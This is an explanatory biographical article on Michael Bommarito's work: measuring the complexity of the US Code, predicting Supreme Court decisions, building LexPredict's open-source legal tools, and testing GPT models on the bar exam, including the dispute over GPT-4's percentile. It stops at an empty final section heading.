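# Michael Bommarito: from computational legal studies to 273 Ventures

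## Education at Michigan and the measurement of law as a network

Michael J. Bommarito II is a researcher and entrepreneur who applies mathematics, software and language models to law. His first papers on federal statutes date from 2009 and 2010, when he was at the University of Michigan. In 2017 he and his co-authors published an article in *Science* on legal complexity and a statistical model of Supreme Court decisions. LexPredict, the legal technology company he co-founded and ran, was acquired in 2018. In 2024 a journal published a paper he co-wrote on GPT-4 and the bar exam. According to Stanford Law School's profile *Michael Bommarito*, he is now chief executive of 273 Ventures, a legal data company, and an affiliate of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics.

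Several technical terms recur throughout this work. A network is a set of items, such as the sections of a statute, and the links between them, such as citations. Natural language processing is the use of software to extract information from ordinary text or to produce such text. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, called training data, to predict what comes next, which allows it to write and answer questions. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

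### Michigan and the start of the work with Katz

In LinkedIn text reproduced in Taplio's *Michael Bommarito's Linkedin Analytics*, Bommarito lists, without dates, three degrees from the University of Michigan, Ann Arbor: a bachelor's in mathematics, a master's in political science and a master's in financial engineering. He also lists a fellowship at the university's Center for the Study of Complex Systems under IGERT, a National Science Foundation program for interdisciplinary graduate training.

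His early papers are first-hand evidence for most of this. *Properties of the United States Code Citation Network* (Bommarito and Katz, 2009) listed his departments as political science and mathematics. A few months later, *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (Bommarito and Katz, 2010) listed political science and financial engineering. Both papers acknowledge an IGERT fellowship at the center, though neither names its holder. The bylines are evidence of his departments but not his degrees, so the source for the degrees is still Bommarito's own account.

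None of these biographies lists a law degree, although the LinkedIn text mentions an adjunct professorship at Michigan State's law school. The Stanford profile and the bookseller Bookswagon's author page, *Michael J Bommarito*, list no degrees at all.

Daniel Martin Katz was the lawyer in the partnership. His curriculum vitae lists a law degree and a master's in public policy, both from Michigan in 2005, and a Michigan doctorate in political science and public policy from 2011. His dissertation treated law as a complex adaptive system, one whose overall behavior results from many actors adjusting to each other. In *Harnessing Legal Complexity*, a 2017 post on Computational Legal Studies, Katz traced their joint work back more than a decade, to when both were graduate students at the complex systems center. Their papers don't list individual contributions. Judging by their training, Katz brought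 the law and the study of political institutions, and Bommarito, who also organized user groups for the languages Python and R, brought the mathematics and much of the programming.

The post appeared on Computational Legal Studies, the blog that Katz and Bommarito wrote together. The blog shares its name with the field, which treats laws, court decisions and contracts as data to measure or model by computer. The two previewed work in progress there, including an early version of their complexity research in 2010, three years before the draft paper.

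### Turning the United States Code into data

The United States Code is the official arrangement of federal statutes by subject. An office of the House of Representatives compiles it, and in 2010 it had 49 titles, including Title 26 on taxes and Title 18 on crimes. Bommarito and Katz worked from three electronic copies, dated October 2008, November 2009 and March 2010. The Legal Information Institute at Cornell supplied them in a format that labels every unit of the text.

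They began with the Code's hierarchy, making each title, chapter, part and section a node and linking each unit to the units directly inside it. This produced a tree with the whole Code at the root and the sections as leaves. They stopped at sections because a section is the only unit certain to contain complete grammatical sentences. They merged text from lower levels into its section, so the clause on charities, 26 U.S.C. 501(c)(3), counts as part of section 501.

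They then added the citations, drawing a link between two leaves wherever one section refers to another. These links can connect sections in different titles of the tree, since a tax provision can cite a criminal one.

Finally, they split the text of each section into tokens and counted how often each token occurs. The resulting frequency distribution keeps the section's vocabulary but discards the word order.

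| | October 2008 | March 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 57,947 | 59,988 | +3.5% |
| Citation links | 82,208 | 85,921 | +4.5% |
| Total words | 22,823,405 | 24,224,985 | +6.1% |
| Average words per section | 468 | 480 | +2.5% |

All of these grew in about 17 months, with the text growing by roughly 2,700 words a day. Some of that growth may come from older legislation, because Congress passes laws faster than the House office can place them in the Code, and the office works through the Code title by title. For the same reason, Bommarito and Katz declined to compare the growth of individual titles.

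Citations are spread very unevenly across sections. Bommarito and Katz used the March 2010 copy for the current version of the citation paper. In that copy, the most cited section was 26 U.S.C. 501, which contains the charity clause, with 261 incoming citations. The section with the most outgoing citations, at 119, was 18 U.S.C. 2516, which authorizes wiretaps and lists the crimes that justify them.

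Distributions this lopsided often follow a power law, in which the number of items with *k* links is proportional to *k* raised to a fixed negative power. One common explanation is that popular items attract still more links. Bommarito and Katz tested whether the Code's citations follow a power law and mostly rejected the idea. The fit was poor for incoming citations (p = 0.084, where a low value counts against the model) and plausible for outgoing ones (p = 0.58), but only over a narrow range. When they divided each section's citations by its length in words, the power law failed for both incoming and outgoing citations. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of citations per word follows a bell curve, fitted well. They concluded that the usual explanations for power laws do not apply to the Code.

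### Entropy, by example

Word counts say nothing about variety. A hundred-word section could repeat one word a hundred times or use a hundred different words. To tell such cases apart, Bommarito and Katz borrowed Shannon entropy from information theory:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of a section's tokens that are the word *w*, and the sum is over each distinct word in the section. The result is in bits.

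Two invented provisions, each eight words long, illustrate how entropy is calculated when punctuation is ignored. In "No dogs, no cats, no birds, no fish", "no" makes up half the words and each of the four animals one eighth, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + 4 × (⅛ × 3) = 2 bits. "Owners must leash dogs near any public playground" uses eight different words, so its entropy is 8 × (⅛ × 3) = 3 bits, the maximum for eight words.

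Bommarito and Katz assumed that each word stands for a distinct concept, so that higher entropy means a wider mix of concepts in one place. They called this "concept variance" and warned against equating complexity with difficulty. The average section in October 2008 scored 5.89 bits, compared with about 6.7 for the first two paragraphs of their own paper. By March 2010, the share of sections scoring between 4.5 and 6 bits had fallen and the share scoring between 6 and 8 had risen, which they took as a sign of rising legal complexity.

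That inference is weaker than it looks because the maximum possible entropy rises with length, from 3 bits for eight tokens to nearly 9 for a section of average size. Sections were getting longer over the same months, which may explain part of the rise in entropy.

### Scoring and ranking the titles

In an August 2010 post on the Computational Legal Studies blog, *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, Katz and Bommarito had already conceded that a bigger Code is not necessarily a more complex one. They gave their full answer in an August 2013 draft paper of the same title, which *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published in 2014. They criticized earlier empirical work for going no further than simple measures of size, such as the number of pages in a bill. They proposed instead to measure how much work a person must do to learn a body of law in order to decide whether to comply with it.

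Van den Belt and Prakken later applied the method to Dutch law, and their paper *Measuring the Complexity of Dutch Legislation* gives the clearest step-by-step account of it. The measure has three parts.

- **Structure.** The size of a title's tree, or the average depth of its nodes. More units mean more to read, and deeper ones suggest more specialized rules.
- **Language.** The entropy of the words. Katz and Bommarito also reported the number of tokens and the average word length.
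- **Interdependence.** The citations a title makes to other titles, minus the citations it receives from them. A title with a high net figure sends its readers elsewhere more often than it serves as a reference for others.

Katz and Bommarito ranked every title on one measure from each part and averaged the three ranks. A title that came first, third and eighth would score 4. One version used tree size, entropy and net citations. In another, they tried to correct for size by replacing tree size with average depth, and net citations with net citations per section. They released the code and data, so anyone can rerun or change the ranking.

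Title 42, Public Health and Welfare, which contains Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security, ranked first, and the tax code was well behind in second place. The health law professor Outterson (2013) reported this result with some amusement in *Empirical proof health law is complex*. Katz told him that the data were from 2010, before the Affordable Care Act was added to the title.

The result surprised people who assumed that tax law must be the worst. Bommarito (2013), in *Is the Tax Code the longest Title?*, answered readers' most common question. Title 42 had the most words and the most sections, while Title 23, on highways, had the most words per section. Title 26, the tax code, did not rank first on any of these measures. But Bommarito also doubted that titles are the right units to compare. Title 42 covers commercial space transportation and farm housing as well as health care, so a person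 with a Medicare question never has to learn most of it. It ranks first partly because of how the Code's compilers sorted the statutes.

The score doesn't measure how hard a law is to obey. "Trustees shall apportion accrued income among contingent remaindermen" has eight different words and scores 3 bits, the same as the rule about leashing dogs. Shuffling either sentence into nonsense wouldn't change its score. The score also doesn't reflect the cost of compliance or the vagueness of a word like "reasonable".

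Van den Belt and Prakken ran the method on 1,120 Dutch acts and found that it transferred without trouble, but they had several objections. Entropy followed the size of an act very closely (a correlation of 0.93), so in the size-corrected score they replaced it with a readability formula based on sentence length and syllables. That formula normally runs from 0 to 100, but an act dividing the Wadden Sea among provinces scored −58 because its sentences averaged 356 words, a kind of difficulty that entropy does not measure. They also noted that a citation can save the reader from repeated text and that a deep hierarchy can work like an index, so two of the three parts of the score may sometimes count helpful features as complexity. Equal weighting of the ranks has no particular justification either. They suggested testing the scores against how well actual users perform, which would be the most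 useful check because the approach rests on a claim about what people find hard to learn.

### *Science*, and the comparison with Germany

A ranking also does not show whether any title is more complex than it should be. In *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity*, Ruhl and Katz (2015) distinguished describing a law as complex from judging it *too* complex, and they wanted evidence for both claims. J.B. Ruhl, a law professor at Vanderbilt, then joined the Michigan pair for a two-page article in *Science*, published on March 31, 2017. In *Harnessing legal complexity*, Ruhl, Katz and Bommarito (2017) argued for using the tools of complexity science to improve law. The article brought the research program to a general scientific readership, but the large measurements came later.

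The first of them, *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* by Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), did not involve Bommarito. The team built yearly networks of federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. American statutes grew by 51 percent in words and German ones by 64 percent, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Chicago-Kent Professor Measures Quantifiable Growth of Modern Law*. To see which subjects were growing, the team grouped chapters that cite one another heavily, regardless of title, which avoids the problem Bommarito had raised about Title 42. They attributed most of the growth to the welfare state and the taxation that pays for it.

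Bommarito joined the same team for the sequel, *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021), which covered 1998 to 2019 and added regulations, the rules that government agencies write under powers the legislature gives them. American federal regulations grew 92 percent, from 43.9 million to 84.3 million tokens, while American statutes grew 41 percent. In Germany, statutes grew faster than regulations. A study of the United States Code alone, like the Michigan papers, therefore leaves out the larger and faster-growing part of American federal law.

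These totals are not comparable with the 2010 ones. The 2010 paper counted 24.2 million words in the Code, and the 2021 paper counted 21.4 million in the Code of 2019, although the Code had not shrunk. The earlier count used a tokenizer that treats punctuation marks as separate tokens, while the later one split the text at spaces.

The citation counts are also incomplete. Coupette and colleagues included references to specific sections in standard formats but left out references to whole chapters or to acts by their popular names, which are common, especially in American regulations. The citations they counted had become more concentrated in the most heavily cited sections. They considered this consistent with popular sections attracting still more citations, an explanation that fits poorly with the conclusion of the 2009 paper. They also took a milder view of the growth because, if more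 and more references lead to the same few sections, the difficulty of navigating the law increases more slowly than the number of references suggests.

The longest data series so far complicates the early finding on entropy. In *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the Code from 1926 to 2023, using a language model to repair the scanned text of older editions. They divided entropy by its maximum for the vocabulary in use, putting it on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a clear decline for the Code as a whole. Bommarito and Katz had measured individual sections over 17 months without this adjustment. Both results can be true if individual sections mix more words while the Code as a whole uses its most common words more heavily.

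## Predicting Supreme Court decisions and building LexPredict

In 2014, the year their ranking of the United States Code appeared in print, Katz and Bommarito were at Michigan State University's law school and working on predicting court decisions. They also taught Legal Analytics, a two-credit course on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Katz (2024) dates the course to 2014 and 2015 in his curriculum vitae. According to Computational Legal Studies, it covered case prediction, judicial behavior, the sorting of documents in litigation and the forecasting of prices and staffing. A three-credit course, Quantitative Methods for Lawyers, covered the statistics. They believed Legal Analytics was the first machine learning course for law students.

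Sources disagree about Bommarito's title. The blog referred to "Professors Katz + Bommarito", and the legal research company Fastcase called him a law professor. Stanford Law School calls him an adjunct professor, the usual title for someone who teaches part-time alongside other work. This matches his LinkedIn text and is probably more exact, since he was also running a company at the time.

### The Supreme Court model

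Josh Blackman, a law professor at South Texas College of Law Houston, joined Katz and Bommarito for the prediction work. They released the first version of their paper, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014), in July 2014. In *The Next Evolution of SCOTUS Predictions*, Blackman (2014) reported that their model correctly predicted 69.7 percent of the Court's decisions in a test going back to 1953. The final version, *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017), appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE* on April 12, 2017, and extended the test to about 28,000 cases and 240,000 justices' votes from 1816 to 2015.

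In most cases, the Supreme Court reviews a lower court's decision, and each Justice votes to affirm or reverse it. The model predicts each Justice's vote, then predicts that the Court will reverse if most of the predicted votes favor reversal.

The inputs come from the Supreme Court Database, in which scholars have coded the Court's cases by hand. The inputs include the parties, the legal issue, the court the case came from, that court's decision and the Justices' reason for hearing the appeal. Katz and colleagues added each Justice's record up to that point, such as how often the Justice had voted to reverse or dissented, and how far the Justice's usual political leaning was from that of the lower court's decision. They turned each category into a separate yes-or-no column, which gave the table 1,501 columns by 2015.

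One input, the time between oral argument and decision, helps because the quickest decisions are usually unanimous, but its final value is known only on the day of the decision. Katz and colleagues replied that a user could update the figure as the weeks pass. That is a fair answer, but it means the published accuracy describes forecasts made at the last moment, and a forecast made soon after argument might be less accurate.

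The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts past votes through a series of yes-or-no questions. A hypothetical tree might first separate votes by whether the lower court's decision was liberal, then by whether the Justice had reversed in more than 60 percent of earlier cases. If most past votes in the resulting group were reversals, the tree predicts reversal for any new vote in that group. A single tree is unreliable because it can fit chance patterns in the data. A random forest builds each tree from a different random sample of past votes and a random selection of inputs, then averages the trees' predictions. They make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the average.

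Katz and colleagues started with 125 trees and added five each term. When a Justice joined or left the Court, they built a new forest.

For each term, the model learned only from earlier terms. A prediction for January could not draw on decisions from the previous December, because both months fall in the same term, which begins in October. This matters because a model trained on the decisions it is tested on can look accurate without being able to forecast new ones. One earlier model required some of the Justices' votes in a case as input to predict the others. Another had matched or outperformed legal experts for the term that began in 2002, but it worked only for one set of nine Justices.

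A score of 70 percent has to be judged against how well a simple rule would do. Lawyers usually guess reversal every time, which would have been right in 63 percent of cases over the most recent 35 terms. But affirming was more common for most of the Court's history, so Katz and colleagues used a rule of guessing whichever outcome was more frequent over the previous ten terms. They picked ten because it gave nearly the best results on the full historical record, a choice that favored the rule over their own model.

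| | Case outcomes | Justices' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Ten-term rule | 67.5% | 66.2% |

The gain on cases is 2.7 percentage points, or about four extra correct predictions a term. The gain on votes is larger but less certain. The paper reports that the model correctly classified 48 percent of votes to reverse and 84 percent of the rest. Those rates imply an overall accuracy of about 70 percent, not the reported 71.9 percent.

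Across 28,000 cases, even a small gain is unlikely to be luck, and all three of the paper's statistical tests favored the model. The result is good evidence that facts available before a decision contain information that a simple rule misses, but much weaker evidence that the model would help with a case today. Most of its advantage built up after the Civil War, and under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, it fell behind both the ten-term rule and always guessing reversal. The gain also does not explain why Justices vote as they do, since an input can predict votes without influencing them. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would work in any period, and they acknowledged that someone interested in a single period might choose another approach.

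### Pooling human forecasts

The same three researchers also studied human forecasters. FantasySCOTUS is a free online contest in which anyone can earn points by predicting the Justices' votes. Its first prize has ranged from a trophy to $10,000. The contest began in 2009, four years before Bommarito's company, and Blackman had co-written an article on its results by 2011, though Fastcase credits Bommarito and his team with pioneering it.

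*Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analyzed 636,859 predictions by 7,284 people on 425 cases, from the terms that began in 2011 through 2016. Most participants left after one term, and only six took part in every term. The researchers tried 277,201 ways of combining the predictions, varying how many people to include, how much experience to require and how much weight to give the best performers. Each method could rank participants only by their results in cases already decided.

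| Method | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guess reversal | 64.6% |
| Majority of all forecasters | 66.4% |
| Most accurate forecaster so far | 65.7% |
| Most accurate forecaster with at least five cases | 72.8% |
| Average of all 277,201 methods | about 74% |
| Best of all 277,201 methods | 80.8% |

A plain majority vote of the crowd barely beat the simple rule. The best method used only the top 22 forecasters among those who had predicted at least five earlier cases. It gave each one about 10 percent less weight than the person ranked just above, so the last counted about an eighth as much as the first. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting a few good forecasters.

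The 80.8 percent figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers could identify the best method only after seeing all the results. The average of about 74 percent is a better guide to what someone choosing a method in 2011 could have expected. That is still impressive because all but eight of the methods predicted case outcomes better than the simple rule under the Roberts Court, where the random forest had struggled. However, the crowd's 74 percent is not directly comparable with the forest's 70.2 percent, because the crowd's figure covers six terms and the forest's covers two centuries.

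### Do decisions move share prices?

Accurate predictions would be worth money to investors if the Court's decisions affect companies' share prices. In *Law on the Market?*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2015) tested whether they do. Expert coders reviewed 1,363 cases from terms beginning in 1999 through 2013 and picked out 211 that could plausibly affect a listed company or an industry. For these, the researchers collected share prices at five-minute intervals around the decision. They estimated how each share normally moved with the S&P 500 index and treated any remaining movement over two trading days as an abnormal return.

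They found statistically significant abnormal returns in 79 of the 211 cases, or 37 percent, with an average size of 4.4 percent. Those 79 cases were about 6 percent of all the cases they reviewed.

Some of these 79 cases may be false positives. The researchers calculated the number expected by chance as if they had run one test per case, but they ran 1,573 tests, an average of more than seven per case. The more tests a case has, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The count of individual tests is stronger evidence, because 298 of them, or 19 percent, were significant, compared with the about 5 percent expected by chance.

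Share prices were often slow to adjust to decisions. In June 2013 the Court ruled that naturally occurring human DNA cannot be patented, a serious loss for the testing company Myriad Genetics. Inaccurate news reports led investors to treat the ruling as a victory at first, but Myriad's shares fell by more than 20 percent over two days. Across the sample, much of the movement came overnight, after the first day of trading. The size of price moves around oral argument was related to the size of moves after the decision, but their direction did not predict the later direction, so investors seemed to know which cases mattered but not who would win.

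The study can't separate the effect of a ruling from the effect of surprise. A ruling that everyone expects may transform a company's prospects without moving its shares that day, because the price already reflects it. Katz's CV still lists this study and the crowd study as working papers.

### LexPredict and its products

Katz and Bommarito founded LexPredict in 2013, according to Legal IT Insider's *Legal tech deal*. Bommarito was chief executive and Katz was chief strategy officer. Blackman listed the company as an affiliation on the crowd study, though Legal IT Insider does not name him as a founder. LexPredict sold software and consulting and had about 20 staff by late 2018.

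LexSemble, launched in 2016, applied the approach of the FantasySCOTUS contest to legal work. According to Computational Legal Studies, an organization could collect its lawyers' forecasts of how a lawsuit, a deal or a regulator's decision would turn out, then give more weight to the better forecasters. The main use was case assessment, or estimating early whether a dispute is worth fighting. The contest is only partial evidence that this would work, because it had thousands of players and a steady supply of decided cases by which to rank them, while a company's legal department may have a few lawyers and wait years for an outcome.

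**LexNLP** extracts information from legal text. Bommarito, Katz and Detterman (2018) listed more than 18 kinds of item it can find, including dates, sums of money, citations and conditions such as "unless and until". They trained parts of it on hundreds of thousands of contracts from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. Legal text needs its own tools because general-purpose software mishandles its conventions. In one of their examples, a standard program mistook the periods in "U.S.C." for the ends of sentences and split a passage into five sentences, where LexNLP found three.

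Another of their examples is the opening sentence of an agreement to sell property. It sets an effective date of October 12, 2012, and names Wesley Village Development, LP as the seller and KBS-Legacy Apartment Community REIT Venture, LLC as the buyer. It also defines the terms "Agreement", "Effective Date", "Seller" and "Buyer".

LexNLP first picks out every string that could be a date, which produces many false matches. A statistical model then removes the unlikely candidates, and LexNLP returns October 12, 2012 in a standard format that a database can sort. A separate function returns the two company names, with "LP" and "LLC" split off as their legal forms. A third function returns "Effective Date", "Seller" and "Buyer" but misses "Agreement". LexNLP returns these results as separate lists, so a further step would have to record that Wesley Village is the seller.

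LexNLP handles sums of money in a similar way. A later sentence in the same contract sets a deposit of $1.25 million in two parts and writes each amount in both words and figures. LexNLP reads both forms and returns six amounts for three sums. Bommarito and colleagues checked the software against thousands of test examples but reported no overall error rates, so readers can't tell from the paper how often it fails.

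At the time of the paper, tools for recognizing clause types such as confidentiality or insurance had yet to be released. LexPredict's *About LexNLP* later listed them among the package's features.

ContraxSuite is the application built around LexNLP for searching and analyzing large collections of contracts. Its users included law firms, corporate legal departments and outside review teams. The global law firm Baker McKenzie chose it for one of its services, according to Computational Legal Studies.

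### Why LexPredict gave software away

In August 2017, LexPredict released ContraxSuite on the code-sharing site GitHub with no license or per-document fees, according to Computational Legal Studies' *LexPredict Team Releases Open Source Analytics Platform ContraxSuite* (2017). It also released LexNLP that year. LexPredict's other releases included a machine-readable version of the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* and a program for building research databases from EDGAR, according to Computational Legal Studies' *OpenEDGAR*.

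LexPredict planned to make money from support, customization and data. Its model was Red Hat, a business built on services for the free operating system Linux. Bommarito saw room for "a Red Hat in legal" (quoted in Computational Legal Studies, 2017). LexPredict also argued that some sellers of legal AI made outlandish claims, and that open code would help with some obstacles to adoption. Customers can inspect and test open software before relying on it.

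The license also protected the company's own position. LexPredict had announced a "permissive" license, but it released ContraxSuite under the Affero General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or runs one as an online service, to share the modified code. A business that wanted to keep its changes private could ask LexPredict for different terms. The company said that granting such terms to everyone would undermine the open project. Bommarito and colleagues said they used the Affero license for LexNLP because it let them include the widest range of other open-source software.

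### The sale to Elevate

On November 14, 2018, Elevate, a Los Angeles company that provides legal services, consulting and technology, announced that it had bought LexPredict. The companies had been formal partners since June 2017 and had worked together for Cisco, using AI to speed up contract analysis and due diligence for corporate acquisitions. They did not disclose the terms of the sale, according to ABA Journal's *Legal tech company Elevate Services acquires data analysis company LexPredict*.

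In Elevate's announcement (2018), Pratik Patel, its vice president of innovation, said the merger would let the company add AI to its legal management software more quickly. Elevate also planned tools to check law firms' bills and predict litigation costs. In Artificial Lawyer's *What the Elevate/LexPredict Deal Means + Interview with Dan Katz* (2018), Katz said LexPredict agreed to the merger because Elevate had many customers with interesting problems, a worldwide sales operation and lawyers who could work alongside LexPredict's engineers, and because it supported the open-source strategy. Artificial Lawyer added that LexPredict was small enough to be affordable, while better-known rivals such as Kira Systems might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

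Katz spoke for LexPredict in both places, so Bommarito's own reasons may have been different. Stanford's profile of Bommarito mentions the 2018 sale and his present job at 273 Ventures, but no position at Elevate. He and Katz kept publishing together, including *Legal Informatics* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), which they edited with Ron Dolin.

Elevate promised to continue the open-source approach, and the code remained public. Ecosyste.ms' *LexPredict ContraxSuite* dates the last change to ContraxSuite's public version to February 2023, so development later stopped or moved elsewhere. LexNLP was updated for longer. In mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms' *LexPredict / lexpredict-lexnlp* dated its last change to about a year earlier. LexNLP had 728 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), compared with 165 for ContraxSuite.

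## Stanford affiliation and tests of language models on legal exams

Stanford Law School lists Bommarito as a "CodeX Affiliate", which is not a faculty post. The listing gives no start date, but the affiliation dates from December 2022 or earlier. That month, Bommarito and Katz (2022) both listed CodeX as an affiliation on *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, their first test of a language model on bar exam questions. They also listed Chicago-Kent College of Law and Bucerius Law School in Hamburg. Bommarito belonged to a legal data science research group at Bucerius, according to the school's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*.

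Stanford also calls him the author of *Legal Informatics*, although he was one of its three editors.

### LexGLUE

In 2022 Bommarito and six co-authors, led by the computer scientist Ilias Chalkidis as first author, published LexGLUE, a standard set of tests for software that reads legal text. In each of its seven tasks, the software reads a text and chooses the labels that apply from a fixed list. One task uses contract provisions, another uses sentences from websites' terms of service that may be unfair to consumers, and two draw on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. LexGLUE also draws on the Supreme Court Database, which had supplied the inputs for the vote-prediction model.

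A year later, *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way* (Chalkidis, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 1,000 examples from each task. ChatGPT averaged 49.0 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both wrong and missed labels. Much smaller models trained on each task averaged 78.9, and random guessing averaged 3.8. The gap was widest on terms of service, where ChatGPT scored 41.4 and the best trained model scored 96.0. Including eight worked examples in the prompt raised ChatGPT's score on that task to 64.7. Chalkidis advised using the smaller models for such practical work. The comparison favored them because ChatGPT had no training on the tasks, but a company sorting thousands of contracts would also have to choose between a small model trained for the job and ChatGPT without that training.

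### The first bar exam test

Most American states require new lawyers to pass the Uniform Bar Examination. Half the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Most questions describe an invented dispute, often with details meant to distract. Bommarito and Katz bought a practice version from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, and gave it to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model often called GPT-3.5. They chose a version they thought the model was unlikely to have seen in training.

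They tried seven kinds of prompt. Some asked for a single answer, some for an answer with an explanation, and some for a ranking. Asking the model to rank its top three choices worked best, though they could not say why. They also trained the model further on 200 other practice questions, but all six resulting versions did worse than the original.

With the best prompt and settings, the model answered 50.3 percent of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, and human test-takers average 68 percent.

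| Subject | First choice correct | First or second choice correct | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 63% | 84% | 65% |
| Torts | 62% | 72% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 52% | 63% | 59% |
| Constitutional law | 49% | 67% | 72% |
| Real property | 45% | 72% | 65% |
| Contracts | 45% | 77% | 70% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 35% | 62% | 71% |

Bommarito and Katz put the usual passing range at 58 to 62 percent, so the model reached a passing level in Evidence and Torts. The margins are thin, given that a real exam has 25 scored questions per subject, each worth four percentage points. Repeated runs do not increase the number of questions tested.

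An invented question shows what a correct second choice means. A cyclist riding at night without lights falls into a trench that a builder left open. A jury finds the cyclist 30 percent at fault, in a state that reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault. How much can the cyclist recover?

- (A) Nothing, because the cyclist was partly at fault.
- (B) All of the damages, because the builder was more at fault.
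- (C) 70 percent of the damages.
- (D) Nothing, because cycling at night is dangerous.

The answer is C. A model that ranks B first and C second gets no credit on the exam, but the question counts as a success in the table's third column.

Across all subjects, the model's first two choices included the right answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bommarito and Katz took this as evidence that the model knew a good deal of law and that confusing questions might explain some of its errors. But the 71 percent overstates how informative the model's rankings were, because it includes every question the model got right with its first choice. On the questions it missed, its second choice was right about 42 percent of the time, better than the 33 percent expected from picking randomly among the three remaining options. In Torts and Civil Procedure, its second choices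 did worse than random picks.

Bommarito and Katz wrote that the model had significantly exceeded their expectations. They predicted that a language model might pass the multiple-choice section within 18 months.

In January 2023, *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of the same model on material based on the American accounting exam. The model answered only 14.4 percent of a 40-question official sample correctly, mainly because most of those questions required calculations. The researchers also wrote 208 multiple-choice questions that required no calculations, and the model's best score on these was 57.6 percent. About 37 percent of its explanations cited at least one source that did not exist.

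### GPT-4 and the full exam

The 18-month forecast came true in less than three months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Bommarito and Katz published a draft paper on its bar exam results with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext, a legal AI company. The final version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), appeared in April 2024.

They used a newer practice exam for the multiple-choice section. GPT-4 averaged 75.7 percent on it, and GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1 percent. GPT-4 beat the human average in five of the seven subjects, all except Torts and Constitutional Law. OpenAI, which made GPT-4, checked its training data for the test questions and reported that it had not found them.

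This time they also tested the two written parts, using questions from July 2022. The essay part has six questions, with about half an hour for each. The performance test has two longer assignments, in which candidates write a legal memo from a supplied file of facts and law. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, which produced more detailed answers than giving it the whole question.

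One performance assignment concerned a marriage annulment by a court in the fictional state of Franklin. GPT-4 correctly recognized that the court could annul the marriage but had no power over property in another state, while ChatGPT missed this distinction. On the essays, GPT-4 made errors dividing the assets of an invalid trust and applying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult limit on how long a property arrangement can remain unsettled.

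Two of the four authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers together. They compared the answers with samples that state bars had published as good, and asked outside lawyers to check a selection. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, and a 4 is generally a passing score.

| Part | GPT-4's result | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75.7% correct | 157 | 200 |
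| Essays | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 | 120 |
| Performance test | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | | 297 | 400 |

The written score of 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent, which converts to 84 out of 120 points. Real examiners adjust written scores to match the spread of multiple-choice scores, so 297 approximates the score GPT-4 would have received.

GPT-4 would still have passed even if its written answers had been graded a good deal too generously. Passing scores range from 260 in states such as Alabama to 273 in Arizona. GPT-4 earned 157 points on multiple choice, so it needed another 116 to pass in Arizona, which corresponds to an average written grade of about 3.5.

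### The percentile dispute

Unlike a passing score, which is fixed, a percentile depends on who else took the test. The March 2023 draft of *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4's total score was "approaching the 90th percentile". OpenAI advertised a score in the top 10 percent of test-takers, which became the best-known version of the result.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the figure that May. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the figure came from a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Many people who take the February exam failed the previous July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against several other groups.

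| Comparison group | Total score | Written parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | about 90th percentile | about 69th |
| Illinois, a recent July exam | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates because the bar examiners do not publish the full distribution of total scores. Martínez assumed a bell curve and inferred its width from average scores and pass rates. He argued in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that first-time test-takers were probably the fairest comparison.

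Martínez also reran the multiple-choice section 50 times and got 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original result. He objected to the written scores because the graders had no official rubric, no training as bar examiners and no procedure for grading the answers blind alongside human ones. He accepted that only very large errors would overturn the pass.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point rebuts the objection that February test-takers are an unusually weak group. On the available evidence, GPT-4 passed comfortably and did better than most people taking the exam, but would not have ranked in the top tenth of a typical July group.

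They also promised to correct misunderstandings in the final paper. In the published version, they acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading process, and they omit the draft's statement that language models can meet the standard for human lawyers in nearly all American jurisdictions.

### Newer models and harder tests

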